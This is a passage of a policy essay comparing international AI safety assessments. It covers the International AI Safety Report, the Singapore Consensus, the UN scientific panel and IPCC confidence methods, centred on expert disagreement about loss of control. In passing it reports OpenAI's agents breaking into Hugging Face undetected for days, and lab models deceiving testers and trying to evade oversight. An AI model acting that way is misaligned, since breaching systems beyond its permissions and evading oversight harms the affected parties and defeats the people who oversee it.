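| May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration" | They have no agreed method for estimating it | Poses no significant risk |
| January 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way back | Implausible, likely, or "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" | The evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate | Can't undermine control |
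| February 2026 | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" | They expect different abilities, tendencies and uses of AI | Shows early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough |

The description of the disagreement has become more useful. By 2026 an official could ask LeCun and Bengio which of the three conditions they disputed, whereas in 2024 she learned only that nobody knew how to settle the disagreement. LeCun would probably point to abilities and badly designed settings, and Bengio to the tendencies that training produces.

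The description of the spread of expert opinion has become less useful because the 2026 summary has no separate group for experts who think loss of control likely. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% could both consider it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. Both the writers and the definition changed between editions, so the change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" doesn't necessarily reflect growing alarm. An expert might well give a lower probability under the 2026 definition, since it requires a more severe event.

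The report's statements about current AI date quickly. In February 2026 it said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, and that models which tried to evade oversight in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took days to notice. OpenAI did regain control, so the incident doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control. But a minister who relied on the February text in August would have underestimated what agents could do.

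### Agreeing on research instead

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out what researchers should study and does not address how likely a catastrophe is. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and produced the document after several rounds of comments. It synthesizes "points of broad consensus" and draws on the International AI Safety Report and on research plans from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

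The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers how to assess AI's risks, including loss of control, and how to build systems that people can trust. Its contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

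People who disagree about danger can agree on research for the same reason that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group could agree on audits. LeCun wants to build guardrails, so he could use better ways to test them. But people who attend a safety conference already think the subject deserves study, so their agreement is weak evidence about everyone else. Agreeing on a research list also doesn't commit anyone to fund the work or act on the results.

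### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and must report every year, according to the United Nations Information Center. The General Assembly asked them to document consensus and disagreement, and to inform policy without prescribing it. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

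The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. That objection was about who should assess AI, so it would apply whatever the scientists found. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members.

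Bengio shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Hinton, Russell, LeCun, Ng and Li aren't members. At least five of the 40 members, including Bengio, have also worked on or advised the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence for officials than agreement between two independent groups would be.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The panel (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Members affirmed a "broad consensus" on the text, but each member did not have to endorse every point.

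Despite the UN panel's mandate, its executive summary doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The summary is also less balanced about timing than the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues weigh the danger of waiting too long against the danger of entrenching rules that don't work. The panel describes the same "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, but its summary explains only the danger of waiting. Although the panel's members had been careful not to draw policy conclusions, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then urged leaders in a statement on a United Nations page to use the evidence to act "without delay".

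Critics have also faulted the panel on other grounds. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that its consensus definition describes AI as perceiving, learning and acting but leaves out the people who build it. He thinks the members tried to be neutral but made a political choice. That choice is relevant to LeCun and Bengio's dispute about the summer's incidents. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are a reason to publish members' interests in full, but they don't show which way anyone's judgement leaned.

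Bengio's own role is the more obvious problem. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that AI companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. The report he chairs is milder. It describes several promising lines of research on keeping AI under control, and concludes that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of escaping control. The drafting process therefore seems to restrain him, but his position as chair still gives sceptical officials an easy excuse to dismiss the report. A co-chair from LeCun's side would remove that excuse.

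Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. He considers climate change a case where an assessment managed both.

### How climate scientists grade their confidence

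The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Under guidance from 2010, its authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how much it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very unlikely" for at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%.

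The AI report's chapters on loss of control use no such scale. They attribute one view to "some experts" and another to "others", without stating how many experts hold each view or how good their evidence is. Grading would help with many of the findings. The AI report could express high confidence that models have deceived testers in laboratories, because several teams have observed it. The claim that people will lose control of AI this century would be graded low confidence, because evidence is limited and agreement is low. Officials might misread "low confidence" as "low probability", although the claim that people will keep control would receive the same grade.

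The IPCC's probability terms would also hide most of the dispute, because Ng's one in 10 million, the 5% median among AI researchers and Hinton's 10% all count as "very unlikely". These figures are answers to somewhat different questions, but a policy choice can depend on how far apart they are. In the earlier example, outside audits were justified at a risk above 1%, and a long pause only above 10%. An AI version of the scale would need several more categories at the low end.

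Governments also have a larger role in the IPCC's work, since their delegates approve its summaries line by line. This process is slow and lets a reluctant state weaken a sentence, but that state can hardly disown the summary afterwards. The International AI Safety Report's writers have more freedom and work faster, but a government can ignore their text without having to say which part is wrong.

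### What consensus leaves out

In *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science*, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors criticised the IPCC's approach, arguing that policymakers needed to hear about extreme outcomes that a consensus may exclude or play down. The IPCC had just projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster, because models couldn't yet represent it. The IPCC had stated the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have missed the most dangerous possibility. The article recommended using experts' individual judgements and giving a fuller account of where panel members disagreed.

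Suppose five of ten experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, three say 5%, one says 20% and one says 50%. The highest minimum they could all endorse in a joint statement is 0.1%. Their average is 8.55%, and the two most worried experts account for 82% of it. An official who used that average to weigh costs and benefits would be relying mostly on two people whose views the joint statement omits. To judge whether they are wrong, she needs to know what they think and why.

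A panel could instead ask each member for an estimate in private before the discussion and again afterwards, then publish all the answers with the reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues moved a little in this direction in 2026 by using forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, but their chapter on loss of control gives no distribution of estimates.

Publishing the spread of estimates has drawbacks. Journalists would probably lead with the 50% estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that putting ten unfounded numbers in a table doesn't justify them. A one-sided panel would mislead readers whether it published separate estimates or a joint text. It would be better to print the estimates alongside a joint text than in place of it, because the joint text would still be the best guide to what the experts agree on.

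The IPCC has since shown that a consensus report can include the extremes. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out. An AI assessment could treat a 50% estimate the same way, by stating that few experts hold it and explaining what would have to be true for them to be right.

### Governments that used the reports and governments that left

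There is little sign that any of these assessments changed a minister's or regulator's decision. The clearest example of possible influence is in California. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, found the evidence compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress in AI. The state's working group later said almost exactly the same in the report that Wiener drew on for SB 53. Bommasani helped write both reports, so the finding may have reached California through him as much as through the document, and the legislature might have passed the law without it.

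Similarly, Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for AI developers. This is the kind of influence Haas described. It depends on whom officials appoint, and LeCun would have just as much of it if they appointed him.

Other governments have mostly offered praise. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings and names Australia's nominee, but mentions no decision based on the findings. A government can endorse a report like this without accepting any obligation to act.

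The United States has withdrawn from the International AI Safety Report. It nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, for the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the 2026 edition lists only the other 29 of the previous year's 30 countries. American researchers and companies still contributed. Bengio and his colleagues give no reason for the absence, but it is consistent with the American vote against the UN panel and with Vice President Vance's refusal to talk about safety at the Paris summit, two weeks after the 2025 edition came out. China has stayed in both the report and the panel.

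The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The US government is therefore best placed to act on these assessments, but it has withdrawn from them. This makes the California route more important, since many of the leading companies are based there.

### Signs that an assessment had worked

The IPCC's successive reports show climate scientists' growing agreement about human influence on the climate. In 1995 the panel wrote that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence. In 2001 it judged it likely that people had caused most of the recent warming, and it raised that judgment to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. By 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. The International AI Safety Report shows no similar change on loss of control, and its 2025 and 2026 editions contain the same sentence,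 "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly."

A change in that sentence wouldn't be enough to show that experts had moved closer together, because a panel can seem to converge when only its membership has changed. If the two most worried experts left the invented panel of ten, its average would fall from 8.55% to 1.9% without anyone changing their mind. A fair test would ask the same people the same question before and after they worked on an assessment, and compare them with similar experts who didn't. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 asked the same people before and after, but without the comparison group, and found that neither side changed its view much.

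An assessment might do better with a narrower question, such as why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The UN panel plans short briefs on new developments and could write one about the incident. LeCun and Bengio would each state beforehand which findings would count against their explanation. If both then accepted the answer, the panel would have settled one part of their disagreement, even if their estimates of extinction risk didn't change. The panel would need OpenAI's records, but its role is only scientific, so it can't compel the company to hand them over.
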